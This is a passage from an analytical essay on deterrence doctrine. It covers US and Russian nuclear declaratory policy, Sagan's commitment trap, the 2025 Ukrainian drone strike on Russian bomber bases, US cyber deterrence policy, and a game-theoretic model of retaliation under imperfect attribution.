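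Governments also make promises, known as negative security assurances, to states without nuclear weapons. In 1995 the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), unless such a state attacked together with a nuclear-armed ally. Russia had given Ukraine a similar promise, with the same exception, in December 1994, as Ukraine was giving up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Governments can later narrow these promises. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan (2000), recounts how in 1996 the United States signed the protocols to a treaty making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, then announced that this would not limit its options if a member attacked it with weapons of mass destruction. The Defense Department had wanted to keep the option of threatening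 Libya.

Under calculated ambiguity, a government says it might use nuclear weapons first but does not say exactly when. The phrase comes from James Baker, the US secretary of state during the 1991 Gulf War. Defense Secretary William Perry gave a typical version in 1996, when he declined to specify how the United States would respond to a chemical attack but promised the response would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating". Washington combines this with the assurance to NPT members, so the ambiguity applies mainly to states the assurance does not cover.

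### The American wording since 2010

Most recent US administrations have set out their nuclear policy in a Nuclear Posture Review. The 2010, 2018 and 2022 reviews share a core statement that the United States would only consider using nuclear weapons "in extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. They differ mainly in how much they add to that statement.

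In 2010 the Obama administration's Nuclear Posture Review strengthened the assurance to NPT members that kept their non-proliferation obligations. If one of them used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would respond with a devastating conventional attack instead of a nuclear one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Defense Secretary Robert Gates said this removed some of the calculated ambiguity, but that "all options are on the table" for states such as Iran and North Korea. For those states, the review kept a "narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack.

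The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), written under Donald Trump, stated that extreme circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks," such as attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, or the systems that command those forces and warn of attack. The list is explicitly incomplete, and the department confirmed it would "retain some ambiguity" about the precise circumstances. It also reserved the right to adjust the assurance to non-nuclear states if new non-nuclear technologies made that necessary.

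Many people read the new sentence as lowering the threshold for nuclear use. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed, saying the idea was already there in 2010 but "we just didn't say what we meant", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal*. Costlow agrees that the rest of the formula copies Obama's almost word for word. If Selva was right, the Pentagon caused alarm just by giving examples of a policy it already had.

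As a candidate, Joe Biden wrote that the sole purpose of the American nuclear arsenal should be to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate against it, but he did not adopt that policy in office. His administration's 2022 review returned to Obama's milder wording, which called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of the weapons. The review described a "very high bar" for using them and rejected both no first use and sole purpose, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation. Allies had influenced the same decision under Obama, when Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany all objected to a change. The second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, does not appear to have published a new formula.

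Costlow defends the American wording, arguing that it makes an attacker bet both that the United States won't answer with nuclear weapons and that the attack will succeed against its conventional forces. Mazzone (2024), in *The Illogic of US Nuclear Declaratory Policy in Today's Strategic Environment*, objects that this logic assumes a single rival. Russian leaders would also hear an American nuclear threat over Taiwan and might conclude that Washington was too busy to take a second risk in Europe, though no crisis has yet tested this.

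### Sagan's commitment trap

Perry aimed his warning at states such as Iraq and Libya. Sagan thought the main danger of such a warning was that it might well be believed.

Sagan argues that a rival judges how likely a threatened punishment is by five things: the interests at stake, the likely damage from counter-retaliation, the leader's general reputation, how legitimate the response would look, and what the leader would lose by failing to follow through. The rival can judge the first four before any crisis, and it will discount speeches about them because every government has a reason to exaggerate. A public threat changes only the fifth, by raising what the leader would lose by backing down, which Fearon calls tying hands. The president therefore becomes more likely to use nuclear weapons if the attack comes anyway, even when he would otherwise have chosen not to, an effect Sagan called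 the commitment trap.

His strongest evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union, in fairly vague terms, against putting offensive missiles on the island. By then Moscow had already decided to send them. After American aircraft photographed the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Since he had said the opposite, he believed he had to act.

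Officials also find it hard to stay ambiguous, and a slip can commit a president to a threat the president never approved. In 1996 a Pentagon official named a nuclear bomb as the weapon of choice against a suspected chemical weapons plant in Libya, and the department then had to deny that it was considering a nuclear strike. In 1998 the general in charge of American nuclear forces told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" if rogue states used weapons of mass destruction. He later tried to correct himself, but the press had already reported his first statement.

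Supporters of ambiguity point to the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in January 1991 that he would pay "a terrible price" for unconscionable acts, and Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons. Iraqi officials later said that the nuclear threat had stopped them. Sagan doubts this, with good reason. Bush's letter also warned against terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraq did both. Baker had separately threatened to remove the Iraqi regime, which may have frightened Saddam more, though fear of nuclear attack was a more dignified explanation to give afterward. Bush had already decided against nuclear retaliation, as he and his colleagues revealed in their memoirs. Sagan feared that a later president, suspected of bluffing too, would feel pressure to make a more explicit threat.

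A nuclear threat can fail even when a rival believes it. The rival may keep its attack just below the level it thinks would trigger a nuclear response, hide its identity, or make the attack look like someone else's. It may also attack by accident, and Sagan thought that nuclear threats make this more likely. A leader who fears that a nuclear strike will destroy his capital has a reason to let his officers retaliate without waiting for orders. Saddam appears to have given this authority to a missile unit that held chemical and biological warheads. On 28 January 1991, American bombs hit an Iraqi ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviets and the Israelis asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. An Iraqi officer with authority to retaliate could not have checked so easily.

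Sagan proposed replacing ambiguity with a promise of conventional retaliation that would be "certain, swift, and devastating". He accepted that this would deter slightly less. Obama's 2010 policy towards NPT members was close to Sagan's proposal, but Sagan wanted it to apply to every state.

### Replies to Sagan

The French analyst Bruno Tertrais asked how there could be a trap when nobody had promised a nuclear response. He did not believe that a president would take the gravest military decision since 1945 to protect a reputation. Costlow similarly argues that a deliberately vague statement creates no strong pressure to act on it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (2009) fairly replies that Tertrais also warned that allies would lose faith in American protection under a no-first-use policy, an argument that assumes reputation matters a great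 deal.

Sagan restated his dilemma in *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats*, a 2001 exchange, asking whether the added deterrence was worth the greater likelihood of nuclear use if deterrence failed. His critic, Susan Martin, argued that a state damages its reputation by failing to punish an attack, and that conventional punishment would protect that reputation just as well as nuclear punishment would.

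A later survey experiment tested this with 1,001 American adults, who read about a fictional president facing a possible North Korean chemical attack. He either threatened an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response, explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons, or made no threat. North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. When the president responded without nuclear weapons, his approval was no lower after the vague threat than after no threat, but it was much lower after the explicit one. After the vague threat, people approved of him less if he used nuclear weapons than if he didn't.

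This is good evidence that voters don't force leaders to carry out their threats, at least vague ones. It is weaker evidence about how presidents behave, because they also worry about allies and rivals and may misjudge the public. Kennedy felt bound by his warnings even though they were vague. The experiment is also a problem for supporters of ambiguity, because a rival has less reason to believe a threat that a leader can abandon without consequence.

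### Russia's clause on drones

Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons are more detailed than the American ones. President Vladimir Putin previewed a revision on 25 September 2024, while Ukraine was pressing its allies for permission to fire their long-range missiles deep into Russia. Putin approved it on 19 November, two days after news broke that Biden had given permission.

Paragraph 19 of Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, published in an official English version by the Foreign Ministry as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, lists five conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use. The last is that Russia has "reliable data" showing a "massive launch (take-off)" of air or space attack weapons and showing that they have crossed its border. These weapons include "strategic and tactical aircraft, cruise missiles, unmanned,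 hypersonic and other aerial vehicles". The equivalent condition in the 2020 doctrine covered only ballistic missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*.

Several things in the new condition remain undefined:

- The number that counts as "massive". It could be fifty drones or five thousand.
- The payload. The wording covers a bomber with nuclear missiles and a cheap drone with a few kilograms of explosive.
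- The standard of proof. The data must be "reliable", but the doctrine does not specify what they must show beyond a launch and a crossing.
- Intent. Two of the other conditions refer to acts by "an adversary", but this one does not mention who launched the aircraft or why.
- The consequence. Meeting the condition makes nuclear use possible, and the president decides.

At least some of this ambiguity is deliberate. The doctrine lists an enemy's uncertainty about the "scale, time, and place" of possible nuclear use among its principles of deterrence, while another paragraph calls for convincing the enemy that retaliation itself is inevitable.

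Russia also now treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's "participation or support" as a joint attack by both. Its 1994 promise to Ukraine had a similar exception for attacks in alliance with a nuclear state, and the new wording adds support. In 2020, the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack was a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. It is now a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. This looks lower, though an analysis from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, suggests that the new phrase probably just explains the old one.

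Ukraine fired American ballistic missiles into Russia's Bryansk region on the day Putin signed. Two days later Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, which can carry nuclear warheads but carried none that day. Russia told the United States about the launch shortly beforehand. Ukrainian drones also continued to cross the border in large numbers. Russia's defence ministry reported shooting down 337 on the night of 11 March 2025 alone. If that was not a "massive launch", the threshold must be very high or depend on something Russia has not published.

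### The attack on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones. It had smuggled them into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries, whose drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying. The lorries stopped near the bases, the cabin roofs opened, and the drones flew the last few kilometres. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. One lorry, bound for a base in the Far East, caught fire before its drones could attack.

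The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft, including bombers that had been firing cruise missiles at Ukraine, at four bases. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Russia acknowledged fires at only two bases.

The drones were partly autonomous. President Volodymyr Zelensky said each had its own pilot, and the pilots steered them through Russia's mobile phone network. According to the SBU, some drones that lost their signal switched to artificial intelligence, continued along a planned route, and set off their warheads automatically at the target. For most purposes this was still an attack by remotely steered drones. Ukraine announced the attack the same day, so nobody doubted who had launched it or why.

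Russia called the attack terrorism. Its negotiators still met Ukraine's in Istanbul the next day, as planned, and the two sides agreed on a prisoner exchange. On 4 June Putin told Trump that Russia would have to respond. Two nights later Russia fired about 400 drones and 45 missiles at Ukraine, and its defence ministry described this as a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". It is hard to separate this reprisal from Russia's routine strikes, because by Ukraine's count Russia had launched 472 drones in the night before the SBU's attack.

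On one reading, the episode showed that the threshold was a bluff. Long-range bombers are one of the three parts of Russia's nuclear forces, and another condition in the doctrine covers attacks on military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". Losing bombers to drones did not trigger a nuclear response, so it is unclear what would. Russia also did not respond with nuclear weapons in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones attacked two of its early-warning radars, which watch for nuclear missiles. The 2020 doctrine, then in force, already contained a similar condition.

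On the other reading, the attack fell outside the published terms. The 117 short-range drones took off inside Russia, so no massed launch crossed the border, and Ukraine had sent more drones across it on some ordinary nights. Russia could still have retaliated after a nuclear attack, because its silos, mobile launchers and submarines were untouched. The joint-attack clause did not clearly apply, since the White House said Ukraine had not told it about the attack in advance. Even if every condition had been met, Russia had promised only to consider using nuclear weapons.

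The second reading is stronger on the border clause, which is plainly worded, than on the infrastructure clause, because Russia has never published how much damage would "disrupt" its response. But a doctrine that only reserves a right can't really be exposed as a bluff, since inaction is always consistent with it. Ukraine did learn that it could destroy nuclear-capable bombers and face roughly the bombardment it was already enduring. The SBU had practical reasons to launch from inside Russia, since small drones can't fly 4,000 kilometres and launching next to the runway left the defenders almost no time. Nothing suggests that it also did so to stay within the doctrine's terms.

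### Russian signalling as analysts saw it in 2026

Russia also sent other governments nuclear signals outside its doctrine. Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, thinks that most of them should not be called threats. He sorts nuclear signals into four types: allusions to nuclear danger, expressed threats, symbolic gestures, and actual preparations for use. Most of the 135 were allusions, or gestures without a change in the readiness of Russian forces.

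Perkovich makes one clear exception. In late September and early October 2022, as Russian troops faced a heavy defeat around Kherson, public and secret evidence indicated that Russian commanders were preparing for the possible use of smaller nuclear weapons. Perkovich worries about exaggeration because people who hear "threat" too often stop preparing for a real one, and anyone who had learned by then to ignore Russian threats could have missed this one. He cites a chronology of Russian nuclear signalling during Biden's presidency that runs to 553 pages.

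The International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank, calls ambiguity "a wasting asset" in *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), arguing that Russia's ambiguous nuclear signals worked at first and then lost their effect. On 27 February 2022 Putin ordered his nuclear forces into a "special regime of combat duty", a term that matched nothing in published Russian doctrine, and Western governments could not tell what had changed. Fear of escalation contributed to their restraint that year. By 2024 they were supplying Ukraine with more advanced weapons and relaxing the limits on their use, because Russia had repeatedly made threats without carrying them out and its patterns had become predictable.

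This explanation fits the order of events, but other things changed over the same period. Ukraine's need for weapons grew, and its allies moved in small steps, from artillery to tanks to fighter aircraft to longer-range missiles, with each step giving Russia little reason to start a nuclear war. This resembles salami tactics used by the defending side. Russia may also have achieved its most important aim, since NATO troops never entered the war. If nuclear threats helped to keep them out, the threats failed only in lesser aims.

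ICDS also warns that when threats lose their effect, rivals become more willing to test boundaries. A leader who wants to restore the fear then has to do something more alarming than talk, such as visibly moving warheads.

### Incidents in which nobody dies

Calculated ambiguity relies on a penalty so terrible that a rival worries about even a small chance of it. No government can credibly threaten such a penalty over a stray drone or a rammed patrol boat. It can credibly threaten only small responses, such as shooting down the machine, seizing the wreck or imposing sanctions. When the penalty is light, a very vague threshold can encourage a rival to go further, as the worked example of A's patrol boats showed.

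Vagueness would probably also lose its deterrent effect faster with drones than with nuclear weapons. States rarely test nuclear thresholds, while drones can cross a border every week, and each crossing shows the owner what the other side tolerates. Western governments took about two years to lose much of their caution towards Russia, and they had to guess its limits from speeches as well as events, whereas the owner of a cheap drone can test a limit in one night.

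The commitment trap should be less dangerous at this level, because sinking an empty boat to keep a promise has far less serious consequences than using a nuclear weapon. The danger returns if a government promises a harsher response than it wants to carry out, as Perry did with the word "overwhelming". Sagan's remedy, to threaten only what the state would be willing to do, therefore applies well here too. So does his warning about officials who improvise, since a naval spokesman can harden a policy on drones as easily as a general hardened one on nuclear weapons.

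However, Russia's clause is a poor model for the wording of policies on autonomous systems. It covers unmanned aircraft but does not mention accidents or lost control. That omission may be tolerable when one person must deliberate before responding, but a government that used the same wording for automatic air defences would commit itself to firing on aircraft that had strayed by accident.

Even a small incident can bear on nuclear doctrine if it damages a warning or command system. Both the 2018 American review and the Russian doctrine address attacks on these systems, which weaken a state's ability to see threats or act. If a software fault made an uncrewed aircraft crash into an early-warning radar, the crash might kill nobody, but the radar's owner would still have to decide, with part of its warning system gone, whether a larger attack was beginning.

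## Cyber doctrine: announcing a response when the culprit is uncertain

Governments have published policies on cyber attacks for about fifteen years, though they usually can't promise to identify the attacker. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2010 that a missile comes with "a return address" and a computer virus generally doesn't. The victim of an autonomous system faces a related problem, since B can identify A's boat by its markings but can't tell why it turned.

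### What governments have published

In May 2011 the Obama administration published its *International Strategy for Cyberspace*, which promised to treat a hostile cyber operation like "any other threat to our country". The administration reserved the right to use "all necessary means" (diplomatic, informational, military and economic) and said it would exhaust the other options before using military force whenever it could. The strategy did not define a hostile act or explain how sure the government would have to be about the culprit. Later that month a military official told the Wall Street Journal that if someone shut down the American power grid, "maybe we will put a missile down one of your smokestacks".

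The strategy did make clear that a cyber attack need not get a cyber response. Rivals kept attacking at a lower level. In November 2014 North Korean hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and leaked its emails, and Obama promised to respond "proportionally", at a time and place and in a manner of his choosing. The visible response was a round of sanctions in January 2015. In 2016 Russian hackers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails during the presidential election. Obama warned Putin in person that September, and after the election he expelled 35 Russian officials.

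In *Recommendations to the President on Deterring Adversaries* (2018), the State Department thought the United States could still deter cyber attacks grave enough to count as a use of force, but was struggling to deter the growing number of state-sponsored attacks below that level. For these lesser attacks, it wanted criteria for what the government would try to deter, a prepared menu of "swift, costly, and transparent consequences", and partners to help impose them. It insisted that the policy would not deter anyone unless the government communicated its outlines publicly and privately.

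This is among the most direct official arguments for publishing. Its claim about grave attacks is harder to assess. The evidence is that such attacks have not happened, but a rival might not have wanted to black out an American city in peacetime anyway. The White House adopted the language about consequences that September but published no criteria.

NATO has published a deliberately vague position. At their Wales summit in September 2014, the allies declared that a cyber attack could lead them to invoke Article 5, the treaty clause under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and that they would decide case by case. In June 2021 they added that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. The word "cumulative" addresses salami tactics by letting the allies add up small attacks that would each fall short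 of an armed attack.

Albania, a NATO member, came closest to testing the vague threshold for invoking Article 5 over a cyberattack. In July 2022 Iranian hackers knocked out many of its government's online services. Albania considered invoking the article but decided against it. In September it instead cut diplomatic relations with Iran, NATO condemned the attack, and the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry. Within days hackers hit the Albanian police's border-control system, and Albania again blamed Iran. The threshold did not prevent the July attack, and hackers struck again despite the response. It is unknown whether the threshold has deterred anything worse.

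The White House set out the current American position on 6 March 2026 in *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*. The administration contrasts itself with predecessors who relied on "ambiguous strategies". It warns that it won't confine its responses to cyberspace and cites recent operations as proof, including the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. But the strategy names no act that would trigger a response and sets no standard of proof, and it omits the 2011 promise to exhaust other options before using force. Rivals can see that the administration is willing to act but not what would prompt it to, so the strategy is still ambiguous.

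Five days later, the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that a promised action plan had not appeared. It also asked how the government would vet the private companies it planned to encourage to disrupt hostile networks, and how it would approve their targets. Involving private companies would make attribution harder for other countries, because a foreign government whose servers went down would have to work out whether Washington had ordered the disruption or a company had acted alone. *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (2026), from the London think tank BISI, warned that the administration was cutting the institutions that would have to carry out its ambitions, and that adversaries were likely to test the gap between those ambitions and its capacity.

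### Biden's list of sixteen sectors

The clearest threshold any American president has drawn in this field came from a summit in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Joe Biden handed Putin a list of 16 sectors and told reporters afterwards that they should be off limits to attack, "by cyber or any other means". If Russia broke these norms, he added, "we will respond with cyber". He also expected governments to act against ransomware gangs on their own territory. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

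Two recent attacks prompted the last demand. In May, a gang called DarkSide, which Americans believed was operating from Russia, attacked Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down the main fuel line to the US east coast for several days. At the end of that month, another gang, REvil, disrupted the meat producer JBS, which paid it $11 million. American officials did not accuse the Russian government of ordering either attack.

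The list included a trigger, a kind of response and, for gangs, a rule about responsibility, so it is a fair test of whether a published threshold changes behaviour. An ideal test would compare attacks on the listed sectors with attacks on everything else, before and after June 2021.

Little falls under "everything else", because the 16 sectors, the US government's standard catalogue of critical infrastructure, cover most of the American economy. They include energy, water, hospitals, banks, farms, factories and "commercial facilities" such as hotels, casinos and shopping centres. Biden mainly left out other kinds of activity, such as espionage and attacks on other countries.

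Attacks on the 16 listed sectors, which include information technology, continued. On 2 July, about two weeks after the summit, REvil attacked customers of Kaseya, a Florida software company, and locked the computers of up to 1,500 businesses. In September a gang called BlackMatter attacked New Cooperative, an Iowa grain business, and demanded $5.9 million. BlackMatter had published its own list of targets it promised to avoid, including hospitals, power plants and pipelines but not farms. When the cooperative protested that it was critical infrastructure, the gang disputed this, replying that the company was too small to count.

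The FBI began counting ransomware complaints by critical infrastructure sector in June 2021, the month of the summit. It received 649 from critical infrastructure organisations in the rest of that year, 870 in 2022 and 1,193 in 2023, with victims in 14 of the 16 sectors each year. These figures can't show whether the list made a difference, because there are no earlier ones to compare them with. They also depend on victims reporting attacks.

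Attacks outside the list also continued. Russian intelligence kept trying to break into American technology companies to steal information. The Conti gang disrupted Costa Rica's government so badly in April 2022 that its new president declared a national emergency. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The satellite network belonged to an American company, Viasat, but most of the victims were not American.

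Some things did change after the summit, and several causes compete to explain them.

- REvil's websites vanished on 13 July 2021, four days after Biden telephoned Putin about Kaseya. They came back in September. In October an operation by the FBI, US Cyber Command (the military's cyber force) and foreign partners drove the gang offline again.
- Large Russian-language criminal forums had banned ransomware advertising in May, a month before the list existed. They seem to have disliked the attention that Colonial Pipeline had brought them.
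- Russia arrested 14 alleged REvil members in January 2022 at Washington's request. It was also massing troops on Ukraine's border and had reasons to look cooperative. The cooperation ended with the invasion.
- The war itself split gangs that had Russian and Ukrainian members.

An FBI deputy director said in September 2021 that he had seen no sign of a Russian crackdown on the gangs. If Putin quietly warned some of them, outsiders would not know.

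No one has publicly shown that the Russian state carried out a major destructive attack on American infrastructure after June 2021. This is only limited evidence that the list worked, because such attacks were not common before. The worst case, the NotPetya malware of 2017, was aimed at Ukraine and spread to American companies. A smaller attack came in January 2024, when hackers tampered with the controls of a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, and it overflowed. A group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn claimed responsibility. Almost two years later, American prosecutors alleged that Russian military intelligence had founded and funded the group. Water was on the list, but the harm was slight and the culprits looked like volunteers. By the time prosecutors alleged the link, any punishment would have come long after the act.

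At most, the list may have contributed to a pause by one gang. It named the sectors but set no threshold for damage, so every small attack on a listed sector was technically a violation, and the US government was never going to respond to them all.

### Fighting below the threshold

Some American strategists had concluded years earlier that no wording would fix this. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued in 2017 that deterrence "is not a credible strategy for cyberspace". Deterrence suits rare, unmistakable acts that a state can forbid. But states hack each other's networks every day, and no single intrusion is worth a war. A government that waits for an intrusion to cross a red line can gradually lose its military secrets to many smaller ones.

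Their alternative, called persistent engagement, is to contest the intrusions all the time. Cyber Command adopted it in April 2018. That September the Department of Defense (2018) promised to "defend forward", meaning to disrupt hostile cyber activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s Cyber Strategy*, the military had always operated outside American borders, and the notable change was that it would do so in day-to-day competition and not only in a crisis. Trump had also repealed PPD-20, an Obama directive governing approval of cyber operations. In a briefing reproduced by the American Presidency Project, White House officials said that offensive and defensive action together would create "structures of deterrence", so the administration had not given up on deterrence altogether.

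In the worked example of A's patrol boats, deterrence works through C, the loss that a response inflicts. Persistent engagement aims to reduce x, what A gains by intruding. If Cyber Command disables a server before hackers can use it, nobody has to decide whether they crossed a line. Attribution also matters less, because the server is a danger whoever rents it. However, the server may be in a third country that had nothing to do with the attack.

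There is some evidence that particular operations worked. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 campaign. In autumn 2020, Cyber Command and Microsoft separately attacked TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Microsoft reported disabling 94 per cent of the network's servers. Cyber Command also sends teams to look for intruders on the networks of governments that invite them, and one team worked in Ukraine in the weeks before the 2022 invasion. The *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* reports "a significant number" of operations since 2018.

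But the TrickBot operators rebuilt, and were spreading malware again within months. The policy's bigger failures were in espionage, which it was partly meant to stop. In December 2020 a private security company, FireEye, discovered that Russian intelligence had been inside several US government departments for most of the year, after hiding its code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. In 2023 American agencies and Microsoft exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American power, water, transport and communications networks, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a future war. It had been in some of them for at least five years, nearly the whole life of the policy. Supporters can answer that there would have been more such cases without the policy, but outsiders cannot check this because most operations are secret.

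Critics also feared escalation. Jason Healey of Columbia University warned in 2019 that rivals might respond to constant American pressure by pushing back harder. A Chinese reading published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2018 linked "defending forward" to the older Pentagon term "active defense", which the US military's dictionary defines as including "limited offensive action and counterattacks". To a Chinese reader, the policy therefore sounded offensive, although Washington presented it as defensive. The feared spiral has not visibly happened, and no exchange of cyber operations is known to have grown into a war.

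The approach would work badly for B's patrol ship. Disabling a server in a foreign country rarely hurts anyone and often goes unnoticed, while sabotaging A's boats in their harbour would itself be an incident.

### Three ways to misread an attack

Persistent engagement is meant to avoid the question of who was responsible for an attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how a government should threaten retaliation when it may punish the wrong state.

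The model has one defender and several possible attackers. Occasionally, one of them gets an opportunity to attack. It gains something by attacking and loses 1 point if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees only a signal, which covers everything it knows about an incident, such as which systems were hit, where the servers were, and the style of the code. The signal can also be that nothing seems to have happened, and it can be misleading.

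- **A false alarm** is a signal of attack when there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that someone, apparently Russian hackers, was trying to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired hackers to run a test.
- **A detection failure** is an attack that goes unnoticed. For over a year Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage while the Stuxnet worm damaged their centrifuges.
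- **A misidentification** blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible action against Iraq, someone broke into its military computers through Abu Dhabi. Investigators suspected Iraq, and Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The defender gains y points, where y is between 0 and 1, by retaliating against a guilty state, and loses 1 − y points by retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates only when the chance that the suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. This threshold is 50 per cent when y is 0.5 and 80 per cent when y is 0.2.

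An attacker compares what it would gain with how much attacking would raise its risk of retaliation. A state with a bad reputation already faces some risk, because the defender may punish it even if it does nothing.

### Why one aggressor emboldens the rest

A defender judges who is guilty from what it knows about the suspects as well as from the technical evidence. Suppose an intrusion carries traces that fit state C twice as well as state A. If A and C usually attack equally often, the chance that C is guilty is two in three. If A becomes four times as active as C, the same traces give only a one in three chance that C is guilty. A defender that retaliates only when it is at least 60 per cent certain would have retaliated against C before, but now will not. A's greater activity has therefore made it safer for C to attack, and so C attacks more.

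In a model by Sandeep Baliga and his coauthors, whenever one attacker becomes more aggressive, every attacker attacks at least as often as before. That suggests a flaw in the Pentagon's 2018 plan to concentrate on China and Russia. If everyone expects Washington to blame those two, Iran and North Korea can attack with less risk of being blamed. As they attack more, China and Russia also come under slightly less suspicion. "Anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia," Baliga says in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018).

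Some attackers go further and imitate the obvious suspect. American officials believe that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. In an extension of the model, attackers prefer to impersonate an aggressive state whose own attacks are easy to recognise. The risk of impersonation may be one reason for American caution over the Titan Rain intrusions of the early 2000s. Investigators traced the theft of Army helicopter specifications and flight-planning software to China, but could not rule out that someone else was using Chinese computers, and the United States appears not to have retaliated.

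### When better evidence leads to more attacks

Better attribution often helps the defender. In the model, attacks fall when the defender has fewer false alarms, or when it detects more attacks and can tell who made them. But the defender is better off missing an attack than detecting it and suspecting the wrong state, because such mistakes make it less sure who is behind the other attacks it detects.

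Other improvements backfire, as in an example where Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. At first Israel attacks on 4 out of 5 opportunities and Saudi Arabia on 1 out of 2. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran no longer trusts signs that point to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating in response to them. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which makes Iran doubt signs that point to Israel too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

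The second example has only one possible attacker, North Korea, so the United States cannot mistake one attacker for another. It must tell an attack from a false alarm, and it retaliates only if an attack is at least as likely. North Korea gains a third of a point from attacking. At first the United States can see only a weak sign, such as traffic from North Korean servers. Later it learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks.

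| | Weak sign only | Weak sign and snippet |
|---|---|---|
| If North Korea attacks: no sign | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| If North Korea attacks: weak sign | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| If North Korea attacks: snippet | never | 1/4 |
| If it does not attack: weak sign (false alarm) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| US retaliates after a weak sign | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 of the time |
| US retaliates after finding the snippet | does not arise | always |
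| **North Korea attacks** | **1/4 of the time** | **1/3 of the time** |

The attack rate is stable only when a weak sign is as likely to come from a real attack as to be a false alarm. If the United States always retaliated after a weak sign, North Korea would stop attacking, so every weak sign would be a false alarm and the United States would stop retaliating. If it never retaliated after a weak sign, North Korea would always attack. Without the snippet, the stable rate is a quarter, because real attacks with a weak sign then make up 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 of cases, and false alarms make up 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16.

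With the snippet, some real attacks move out of the weak-sign category. A weak sign then becomes less convincing, because an American analyst will reason that a real attack would probably have contained the snippet. For a weak sign to again mean even odds of an attack, North Korea has to attack a third of the time, since 1/3 × 1/2 and 2/3 × 1/4 both equal 1/6. Better evidence has therefore raised the attack rate from one quarter to one third.

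North Korea's chance of suffering retaliation falls from 6/12 to 5/12 when it attacks, and from 2/12 to 1/12 when it does nothing. A defender that cared mainly about avoiding wrongful retaliation might accept that trade. The numbers are invented, so the example proves that more information *can* hurt deterrence, not that it usually does. The risk to deterrence is greatest when the new evidence clarifies cases in which the defender was already willing to retaliate.

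### Announcing the response in advance

So far the defender has decided how to respond after the attack, when the harm is done and it weighs only the risk of hitting the wrong state. A defender that can commit to a response beforehand also considers the attacks that its threat prevents. The model's main result on doctrine is that this commitment makes every attacker attack less often, or at least no more often. Each attacker also faces more retaliation after at least one kind of signal. Schelling's argument for commitment therefore holds in the model even when the defender is unsure who attacked.

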